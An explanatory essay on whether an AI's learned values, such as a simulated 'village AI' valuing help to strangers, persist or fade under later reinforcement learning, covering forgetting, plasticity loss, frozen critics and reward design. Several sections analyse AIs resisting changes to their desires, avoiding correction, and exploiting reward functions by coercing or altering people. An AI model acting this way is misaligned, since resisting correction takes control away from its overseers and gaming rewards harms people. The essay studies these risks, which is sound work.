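The researchers placed the agent at the start of the puzzle and measured its score, which doesn't show whether it had lost the skill or the motivation. An agent that no longer tries will score as badly as one that can no longer solve the puzzle. They treat the result as forgetting, but also say that it isn't surprising given the lack of immediate reward. The two losses may also be linked, because the agent may soon stop practising a skill that no longer seems worthwhile.

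### Large robot models that forgot very little

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters or methods that train only a small share of the weights. Two years later, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested both and got a very different result.

The researchers used vision-language-action models, large networks that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Each model learned a series of simulated tasks by reinforcement, one after another, without practising earlier ones again. Success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, and sometimes rose, although the researchers had expected heavy forgetting. Retention was still high after 30 tasks.

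To find out why, they removed one ingredient at a time on one set of tasks:

| Training method | Average forgetting | Average success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, small trainable correction | 0.3 points | 81% |
| Imitation of demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 points | 30% |
| Network with 12 million parameters instead of the large model | 11.4 points | 13% |
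| All weights trained, instead of a small correction | 40.9 points | 7% |

The forgetting scores for the last two rows understate how much performance suffered. The score measures how far success on a task drops after the model has trained on it, so a model that does badly throughout gets a low score. The small network's success rate fell from about 67 percent to 13 percent.

Model size matters because a large network has room for changes that don't affect what it has already learned. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly training on a new task changed weights that were important for earlier tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, this interference was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one.

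The small correction, usually called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is the same kind as the robot dog's. It apparently helps by preventing a few layers from changing drastically. Even a large version, with about as much average complexity per layer as full training, produced only 0.6 points of forgetting.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a pretrained agent's skills. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) describes an earlier project in which a pretrained agent's performance collapsed when researchers removed a penalty for departing from its old policy.

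The study by Hu and colleagues is good evidence about interference, but it doesn't test correction. Each instruction specified which task the robot should do, and no later reward contradicted an earlier one. A test of correction would repeat an old instruction, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and reward the robot less for following it. A large AI could therefore probably keep many of its skills from simulation, but the study isn't evidence that it would keep a value that reward opposed.

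### Why does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

Replacing reinforcement learning with imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, had the largest effect in the table. Several studies of language models in 2025 and 2026 found a similar difference. Hu and colleagues explain it by where the training examples come from, an idea they credit to Shenfeld and colleagues.

Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, so it raises the probability of a demonstrated action even if the model would take that action only about once in a thousand attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and would rarely try that action, so training mostly changes how often it does things it already does. The model therefore stays closer to its original policy, and studies have found that models forget less when they stay close.

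Hu and colleagues point out that a reward for success or failure provides only about one bit of information per attempt, while a demonstration can provide thousands of times more. They use this to explain why LoRA is sufficient for reinforcement learning, but it may also mean that rewards provide less new information to overwrite what the model has already learned.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a result that complicates the first explanation. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on science questions and checked which attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, its answers depended on. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still used about 52 percent of the original heads. After reinforcement learning, it used about 68 percent and kept more of its earlier abilities, even though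 its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's than they had after supervised fine-tuning.

So closeness in behaviour may not be what protects old abilities. However, the experiment used only one model, and it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods because reinforcement learning began after supervised fine-tuning. The model must have regained some of its original heads during reinforcement learning, which the researchers suggest can happen.

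A brain-like AGI's actor and critic would learn from reward, but its world model would learn from whatever happened, including events it had thought very unlikely. Because this resembles supervised fine-tuning more than reinforcement learning, the world model's knowledge could be especially vulnerable to interference, even though it would be safe from changes in reward. Varied experience would reduce this risk because the AI would keep encountering examples of most things it knew, while a narrow job would increase the risk.

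### Learners without a critic

The robots in the study by Hu and colleagues learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers also use for language models. GRPO trains an actor but no critic. Like other policy-gradient methods, it changes the actor's weights in proportion to

average of A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better the action turned out than the learner's average for that situation.

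If every action brings the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. If the update uses the raw reward instead of the advantage, individual attempts still change the weights, but the changes cancel out on average because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. The policy can then drift by chance, but reward doesn't push it in any particular direction.

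GRPO estimates advantages by comparing several attempts at the same problem, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe as a substitute for a learned value function. Suppose the village AI is a language model that tries eight replies to a stranger's request. If all eight get a reward of 0.2, it learns nothing from them, even if such replies used to get 1. If seven kind replies get 0.2 and one dismissive reply gets 0.5, the average is about 0.24. The dismissive reply then has an advantage of about 0.26 and becomes more likely, while each kind reply has an advantage of about −0.04 and becomes slightly less likely.

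A critic and a GRPO learner react differently to a general fall in reward. If the reward for both helping and going to market falls to 0.2, a critic that valued helping at 1 will lower its valuation. A GRPO learner has no valuation to lower, so if it was helping 98 percent of strangers, it will tend to keep doing so unless something else brings more reward than helping.

Even then, the learner has to try the alternative. If the AI is kind 98 percent of the time, about 85 percent of its groups of eight replies will contain only kind ones. When reward depends only on whether a reply is kind, the AI learns nothing from those groups. The policy-gradient learner with a strong habit of helping changed slowly for the same reason.

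The argument about re-fitting therefore applies only partly to language models trained in this way. It correctly predicts that continued training will weaken kindness if unkind replies earn more reward, but not that kindness will fade merely because its reward has shrunk or stopped. Some training methods for large models do add a critic. Poyarkov and colleagues, for example, used one that predicts reward with an extra output on the model.

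A learner without a critic also has no clear boundary between its skills and its values. The weights that make it good at calming people may overlap with those that make it inclined to try. If no reward depends on its kindness, then kindness is like an unused skill, in that other training can interfere with it but reward won't correct it. By analogy with the robots, a large model trained gently on other things might stay kind for a long time. The analogy is limited, though, because the robots received an instruction naming each task, and real situations rarely come with an instruction to be kind.

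### When a value outlasts a skill

For a brain-like learner with a critic, the outcome depends on what happens after it leaves the simulation:

| Conditions in the real world | Valuation of helping strangers | Skill at reading faces |
|---|---|---|
| Helping often disappoints, and other work requires reading faces | Falls | Lasts or improves |
| The AI rarely meets anyone | Changes little, apart from interference | Gets no practice and may suffer interference |
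| Helping is as rewarding as before, but the job involves strangers whose faces the AI never sees | Lasts | Gets no practice and may suffer interference |
| Helping is as rewarding as before, but real faces work differently | Lasts | Fails at first, and the AI has to relearn it |

The predicted asymmetry is clearest in the first row. This is also the most worrying case, because ordinary tests of competence wouldn't reveal the change. The AI would read faces, and might explain compassion, as well as before, but it would care less about the people it deals with.

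In the third row, the skill fades first instead, because reward keeps supporting the value while the skill goes unused. An AI that answers calls for help through a text link might stay devoted to strangers for years but become bad at reading their facial expressions.

The case in the fourth row resembles that of the robots that kept the same goals when they moved from simulation to hardware but had to learn new ways of reaching them. A skill can depend on many details that the simulation gets slightly wrong, such as how skin creases around the eyes. A value such as concern for frightened people may depend on far fewer details, as long as the reward function can still detect when people are frightened. If the engineers specify the reward correctly but simulate faces inaccurately, the graduate will at first be kind but clumsy, and practice will make it more skilful without making it less kind.

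## Can an old value be kept from being re-fitted?

Suppose the engineers expect the real world to reward helping less than the village did, but want the AI to stay kind anyway. The AI then has to keep learning about fords, faces and bandages, while the value it assigns to helping has to stay near 1. The engineers might get the second of these without trying, because neural networks can lose the ability to learn.

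### Networks that stop learning

Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it can leave old knowledge intact, but the network has trouble learning anything new.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested whether a network learns less well after many tasks. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and took its 1,000 categories in pairs, so a network might have to tell cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well. On early tasks, it got up to 88 percent right. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a simple linear network, and with some step sizes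 it did worse.

Another of their experiments is closer to the village AI's situation. A simulated ant-shaped robot learned to walk by proximal policy optimization, the method that trained the robot dog. When the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although neither the floor nor the reward had changed.

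So loss of plasticity is a poor way to preserve kindness. The ant lost its best way of walking rather than getting stuck with it. And if the village AI's critic stopped learning while the rest of the AI kept learning, the AI would be much like the robot dog with the frozen critic, which never learned a good gait.

Larger networks seem to hold out for longer, as Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge found in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, and regularly tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Practice in other languages often helped at first, especially in the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The slowdown started after roughly

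T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of training, where P is the number of parameters and each block contains 5 billion tokens, or fragments of text. By this formula, doubling the size of a model delays the slowdown by about 77 percent, and a model with a billion parameters would reach it after about 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to a model three times larger than any they trained, and they describe the effect itself as relatively small.

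Abrupt changes may make the problem worse. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that most experiments switch tasks more suddenly than the real world does, and that a gradual transition can greatly reduce the loss of plasticity. But gradual change may not prevent it entirely, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a slowdown in three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

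*AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown, but lists inactive units and growing weights among the symptoms. Critics may be especially vulnerable. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) mentions the size of TD targets as one possible cause, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a theory of how a network can become less able to approximate the best value function.

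Engineers who want a capable AI will try to fix this problem, and the fix could itself erase old values. Dohare and colleagues had the most success with continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets the units that contribute least to the network. In one experiment, it reset about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. The method gives each unit a score, and at every update the new score is 99 percent of the old one plus 1 percent of the unit's current contribution. Suppose one unit in the village AI's critic responds only to lost travellers. After 1,000 updates without a traveller, its score would be less than a ten-thousandth of what it was, so the method would probably reset it. The AI could then lose a valuation that had lasted only because it never met a stranger, even if it never received a disappointing reward.

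### An AI that protects its own values

An AI that makes plans might also keep a value on purpose. Byrnes gives a human example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He might well find smoking rewarding, but he can't learn to want cigarettes from experience if he never smokes one. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration".

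The general argument is that an agent uses its current values to judge its plans, including plans that would change those values. If it cares about the distant future, it will want its future self to keep working towards the same goals. Byrnes imagines a man who is progressing steadily on a long project to prevent nuclear war. He turns down a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the project would fail without his present motivation. The same reasoning applies to almost any long-term goal, so Byrnes thinks we should expect AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default. Resisting may also be easier for them than for people, since software is easier to modify than a brain.

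The village AI could predict that about ten disappointing meetings would make it prefer the market. If it avoided strangers to prevent this, it would still value helping but wouldn't help anyone.

The agent would do better to choose which strangers it meets. Suppose it alternates between strangers who bring a reward of 1 and strangers who bring 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the value it gives to helping ends up moving between about 0.58 and 0.62. This stays above the market's 0.5, so the agent keeps helping both kinds. People who keep in touch with friends who share their ideals may be doing something similar. But the method fails if the critic learns to tell the two kinds of stranger apart, because it will then value helping each kind separately.

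Byrnes thinks the general argument can be pushed too far. An agent can also have desires that aren't about the distant future, and some of them may lead it to accept or even seek a change in its values. People worry about brainwashing, and young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, but many people are happy with how their values have changed over the decades. One reader of the essay replied that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, so a far more capable AI might behave differently. An AI might also want to prevent a change but be unable to, or fail to see it coming.

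This kind of protection works equally well for bad values. An AI that learned to enjoy deceiving the villagers would have the same reason to avoid being corrected. Which values it protects could depend on the order in which it learned them, or even on the random numbers at the start of training. Byrnes calls this problem path-dependence. The engineers would therefore need to check the AI's values before it could defend them.

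### One edit, then no more updates

The engineers could also protect the old value themselves. The simplest way is to stop updating the critic while the world model keeps learning.

The clearest case is a plan Byrnes proposed in 2023, in which engineers set the final value directly instead of teaching it through reward. The AI first learns enough about the world to have a concept of human flourishing. The engineers find this concept with interpretability tools, which help people work out what a network's internal activity represents. They then edit the critic so that it assigns the concept a very high value, and turn off further updates so that disappointing rewards can't make the AI care less about it.

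To see how such an AI could function, suppose the critic values a thought by roughly adding up the values of its parts. Human flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. The thought of charging its battery has no value to the AI on its own, but the thought of charging it to help people flourish does, so the AI plugs itself in.

Working everything out from a single goal would be slow, though. Learned habits store the results of earlier planning, and an AI that can't update its critic can't acquire new ones. Byrnes therefore thinks it is more realistic to restrict the critic's learning than to stop it entirely. The engineers would let the critic keep learning but make sure that the desire for human flourishing never faded and that no other desire became comparably strong.

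John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has proposed a similar plan and is more optimistic about it. Byrnes expects the AI's beliefs and desires to be in separate but connected parts, while Wentworth expects one large structure that contains both. If Wentworth is right about the structure, engineers would have no obvious way to let the AI's beliefs change while its desires stay fixed.

If an AI has learned its values from reward, stopping the critic's learning completely also preserves the critic's mistakes. Byrnes doubts that engineers could avoid this by stopping early. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often helps because a network tends to learn the simple, real pattern in its data before fitting the noise. But the desire engineers want an AI to have isn't necessarily simpler than the one they want to avoid. Byrnes expects an AI to learn the desire to seem honest before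 the desire to be honest, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong one.

### Stopping some updates

A more selective method would imitate the "power outages" that Byrnes proposes in the brain, with a switch in the learning rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + g × α × (TD error)

When g is 1 the critic learns as usual, and when g is 0 it doesn't learn.

Suppose the village AI gets a reward of 0.4 when it sees that a stranger is safe, but half of the real strangers leave before it can find out. If it counts those meetings as zero reward, its valuation of helping falls to 0.2. If the engineers set g to 0 whenever the AI doesn't find out what happened to the stranger, the valuation stays at 0.4.

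This seems fair as long as the strangers who disappear are as safe as those who return. But perhaps the AI mostly hears from people who come back to thank it, while those it sent the wrong way never return. It would then keep a high value for its help because it never learned of its mistakes. Somebody also has to get the rule for the switch right.

Byrnes once thought that selective updating might help explain human compassion. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines being offered a button that would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. The aliens are too far away for him ever to have contact with them, and nobody would ever know what he did. He wouldn't press it. But an AI whose reward depends only on outward events could learn that harm brings reward whenever it goes undetected.

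To explain part of the difference, he proposed that the brain learns to recognise when it is thinking about another person, and that this recogniser updates only when a person is physically present. At other times it still works, but its learning rate is zero. So people learn compassion from those around them and don't unlearn it when they think about someone far away.

In July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes corrected the lesson he had drawn from this. He still thinks what he wrote was accurate, but he now considers it a mistake to have associated stopping updates with being nice. His reward function protects the aliens because it responds to his belief about whether they are happy. Stopping updates by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The dogs that kept jumping after the shocks had ended had an old valuation that nothing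 corrected.

The correction matters for the village AI because preserving a value doesn't make it good. A switch can keep the AI's concern for strangers from fading, but the AI has to acquire that concern some other way.

### Taking the village along

Engineers could instead let the critic keep learning, but mix recordings of the village into its later training. As and colleagues mixed simulator data into their robots' training in this way, but only for the first few episodes. To preserve a value, the engineers would have to keep mixing in the recordings indefinitely.

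Let f be the share of the critic's training on helping that comes from the village, where the reward was 1. The rest comes from real meetings, where it is 0.2. If the critic gives all strangers the same valuation, it settles on average at

V = f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.2

The value of helping stays above the market's 0.5 only if f is more than 0.375. So more than three in every eight training examples would have to be recordings from the village, for as long as the AI kept learning.

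This arrangement would fail if the critic were capable enough to distinguish the village from the real world. It would learn that helping villagers is worth 1 and helping real strangers is worth 0.2. Both values would be correct, and replaying the recordings would no longer keep up the value of helping real strangers. Replay should therefore protect values better against interference than against correction. It can stop the AI's work in a warehouse from overwriting what it learned about people, but it can't stop the critic from learning that helping real people brings less reward.

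Sending the AI back to the simulated village for more training has a similar weakness. By then it may know that the villagers are software. If its reward depends on believing that someone is really suffering, helping them may no longer bring the old reward either.

### A penalty for changing

Another method penalises the critic for moving away from its old estimates. Write V₀ for the valuation the AI learned in the village, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The update for a single meeting becomes

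V ← V + α[(r − V) + λ(V₀ − V)]

The real reward pulls the valuation one way and the old estimate pulls it the other. On average they balance at

V = (r + λV₀) / (1 + λ)

When r is 0.2 and V₀ is 1, setting λ to 1 keeps the valuation at 0.6. Any λ above 0.6 keeps it above the market's 0.5.

The arithmetic is the same as for replay, with λ/(1 + λ) in place of f, but the penalty applies directly to the AI's valuation of real strangers. The critic can't escape it by learning to tell real people from villagers:

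| Village's share of the total pull | Replay, if the critic can't tell the difference | Replay, if it can | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One quarter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Three quarters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The penalty is just as strong when the old estimate is wrong. If the AI learned in the village that an unfamiliar kind of help was worth 0, and it really brings a reward of 2, the AI with a λ of 1 will never value it at more than 1 on average. The old critic also has to supply estimates for situations it never encountered, and there is no reason to trust those estimates. The penalty wouldn't guarantee good behaviour either, since Cho and colleagues found that slowing a critic's change in this way didn't stop their learners' performance from collapsing.

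Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in the policy instead. They measure how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones with a quantity called the KL divergence, and subtract a multiple of it, β, from the reward. Suppose the village AI helps 98 percent of strangers before it meets the real world, so its odds of helping are 49 to 1. With a reward of 0.2 for helping and 0.5 for going to market, the best policy under the penalty has

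odds of helping = 49 × e^(−0.3/β)

The AI still helps about 95 percent of strangers if β is 0.3, 71 percent if β is 0.1, and only 11 percent if β is 0.05.

Byrnes considers this largely a separate subject, because such penalties preserve behaviour rather than desires. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been there. A penalty for departing from his past behaviour could not preserve that wish, and might well stop him from ever going. He also expects AGIs will have to invent unusual strategies to do the most important jobs, such as protecting the world from other, dangerous AGIs. A penalty strong enough to keep an AI's behaviour familiar would rule these strategies out.

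### Changing the reward

All these methods preserve a value that the reward would otherwise change. The engineers could also change the reward so that it supports the value. Byrnes considers the reward function by far the most important place to intervene in a brain-like AGI.

For the village AI, they would have to add more than 0.3 to the real reward for helping. The addition has to last, unlike potential-based bonuses, which cancel out. If they add 0.4, the total reward becomes 0.6 and the valuation settles above the market's 0.5. Unlike a frozen critic's valuation, it can also recover. If interference from other work knocked it down to 0.1, sixteen more acts of help would bring it back above 0.5, provided the AI tried helping at all.

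But something in the real world has to trigger the extra reward. Byrnes warns that if the reward depends on what people say about the AI, the AI could kidnap their families to force them to say nice things. If it depends on signs of happiness, the AI could alter people so that they show more of those signs. He offers to explain how an AI could exploit any reward function a reader proposes.

Byrnes therefore thinks that the reward must depend partly on what the AI is thinking, as it does when people feel bad about suffering they know about but don't witness. That isn't enough on its own, because a reward for curiosity also depends on the AI's thoughts, and he thinks curiosity makes an AI more dangerous. Such a reward is also hard to build, because the reward function would have to recognise the AI's own concept of, say, a frightened person. Engineers could let the AI watch many videos of people,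 look inside it for the concepts of emotions it had formed, and label them. But the AI's concepts keep changing as it learns, so the engineers would have to decide whether to keep updating the labels.

### Too much sculpting or too little

Byrnes describes the choice as "over-sculpting" or "under-sculpting" an AI's desires. The sculpting is done by TD learning, which makes desires fit the reward function more and more closely. If it goes on too long, the desires fit even the mistakes in the reward function, and the AI exploits those mistakes. If it stops too soon, or in too many situations, the AI keeps desires that were never right or no longer make sense.

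*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* says that with over-sculpting, people can at least read the reward function and try to work out what an AI that maximized it would do. Under-sculpting is harder to reason about, partly because of path-dependence, but the paper treats this as a minor problem. The major one, it argues, is that the concepts to which desires are attached change.

"Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations. As an AI learns more, some of those associations change and others no longer hold. Byrnes mentions talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what people mean by helping and conflicts with the rest. A person facing an unfamiliar case like this would think about it from several angles, notice how each made them feel, and eventually form a view. An AI with fixed desires might form a preference more or less at random,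 or dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace the confused old concept with several better ones, all of which would start with a neutral value, and become indifferent.

The village AI's idea of a stranger in need came from travellers who were lost or hungry. In the real world it will meet a man who refuses food because he is on hunger strike, and a program that asks for help with its electricity bill. It will have to revise its idea of who is in need, and the frozen valuation will then apply to whoever fits the new idea. The value in the critic can stay at 1 while the AI starts helping different people or stops helping people altogether.

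Byrnes thinks an illusion makes this danger easy to miss. When someone asks whether a strange future would count as human flourishing, we imagine it and check whether it seems good to us. The phrase seems to apply sensibly to new cases because our own reactions guide how we apply it. An AI that had only the concept, without humanlike social instincts, would have no such reactions to guide it.

One could try to give the AI a concept that would stay precise in any future the AI might create. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously hopeless, but he knows of no such concept that would also be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and help to protect the world from other AIs. Researchers disagree about how bad the result would be if the concept were vague. Some expect human extinction, and others expect an AI that gradually goes wrong or produces a good future that falls short of what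 was possible. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic failures, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

A reader objected that the terms "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" suggest there is a good middle point between them, when an AI could have both problems at once. The objection seems right, since the village AI's critic could learn to exploit the thanks it gets from real strangers while its idea of who needs help stayed as it was in the village.

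### Byrnes's dilemma

By July 2026 Byrnes had condensed the problem into two dilemmas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. One is the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", which his pessimist raised about pride. If gut reactions keep updating on new labels, those labels will eventually fail to match what the designers meant, but if the reactions stop updating, they will lose their original meaning.

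The "value drift dilemma" applies the same reasoning to values such as the belief that torture is bad. If these values can drift, nobody can say what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking them in prevents the AI from improving morally and may make its values brittle when the world changes.

Byrnes says that both options in each dilemma feel unacceptable to him. For a long time, he rejected some plans because they kept updating and others because they didn't, and he began to suspect that the alignment problem had no good solution. He now thinks this was a mistake, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. People's values also either change with the world or fail to keep up with it.

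If he has to choose, he mostly favours letting values change, just as he favours letting gut reactions keep updating. He also hopes to postpone the hardest cases. In his preferred plan, the AGI starts by thinking about the dangers of advanced AI and discussing them with people, before it deploys any radical new technology. This helps only up to a point, since he thinks philosophical reflection alone could overturn the AI's concepts.

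He adds that the AI can use its own foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. His tentative answer therefore still relies on protecting some old values, but the AI would choose which ones. This is more flexible than freezing the critic, but only as safe as the values the AI has when it starts choosing. Because updating continues, real-world reward will already have been changing those values.

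A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that an AI would be so bad at extending its values to new cases. Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. The commenter also thought that much of human morality comes from culture, which people learn through their world models, rather than directly from social instincts. By this account, almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Others later reasoned their way to wider moral principles, and some people now feel strongly about those principles because they have thought about them so often.

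If that is how it works, a critic can learn from reflection as well as from rewarding experiences, and a well-read AI might keep a value that its daily work doesn't reward. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, but he attributes this to their imitation of human writing, and he expects that future AGIs won't rely on such imitation. He also thinks that people absorb their culture because innate drives make them want to. An AI without such drives could understand every argument for kindness and still not care about being kind.

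Another commenter, replying to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, suggested an AI that predicts where a whole series of changes to itself would lead before it accepts any of them. It would reject changes it expected to end in torture, because it already thinks torture is bad. The commenter thought the AI would also need decent initial values and some willingness to defer to human feedback, or it might defend an arbitrary concept left over from the start of its training just as firmly.

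An AI like this could let experience change how it helps strangers but refuse a series of small changes that would end in indifference to them. The village AI could easily predict how ten disappointing meetings would change it, but would find it much harder to predict the effect of ten years of new ideas, because it wouldn't have had those ideas yet.
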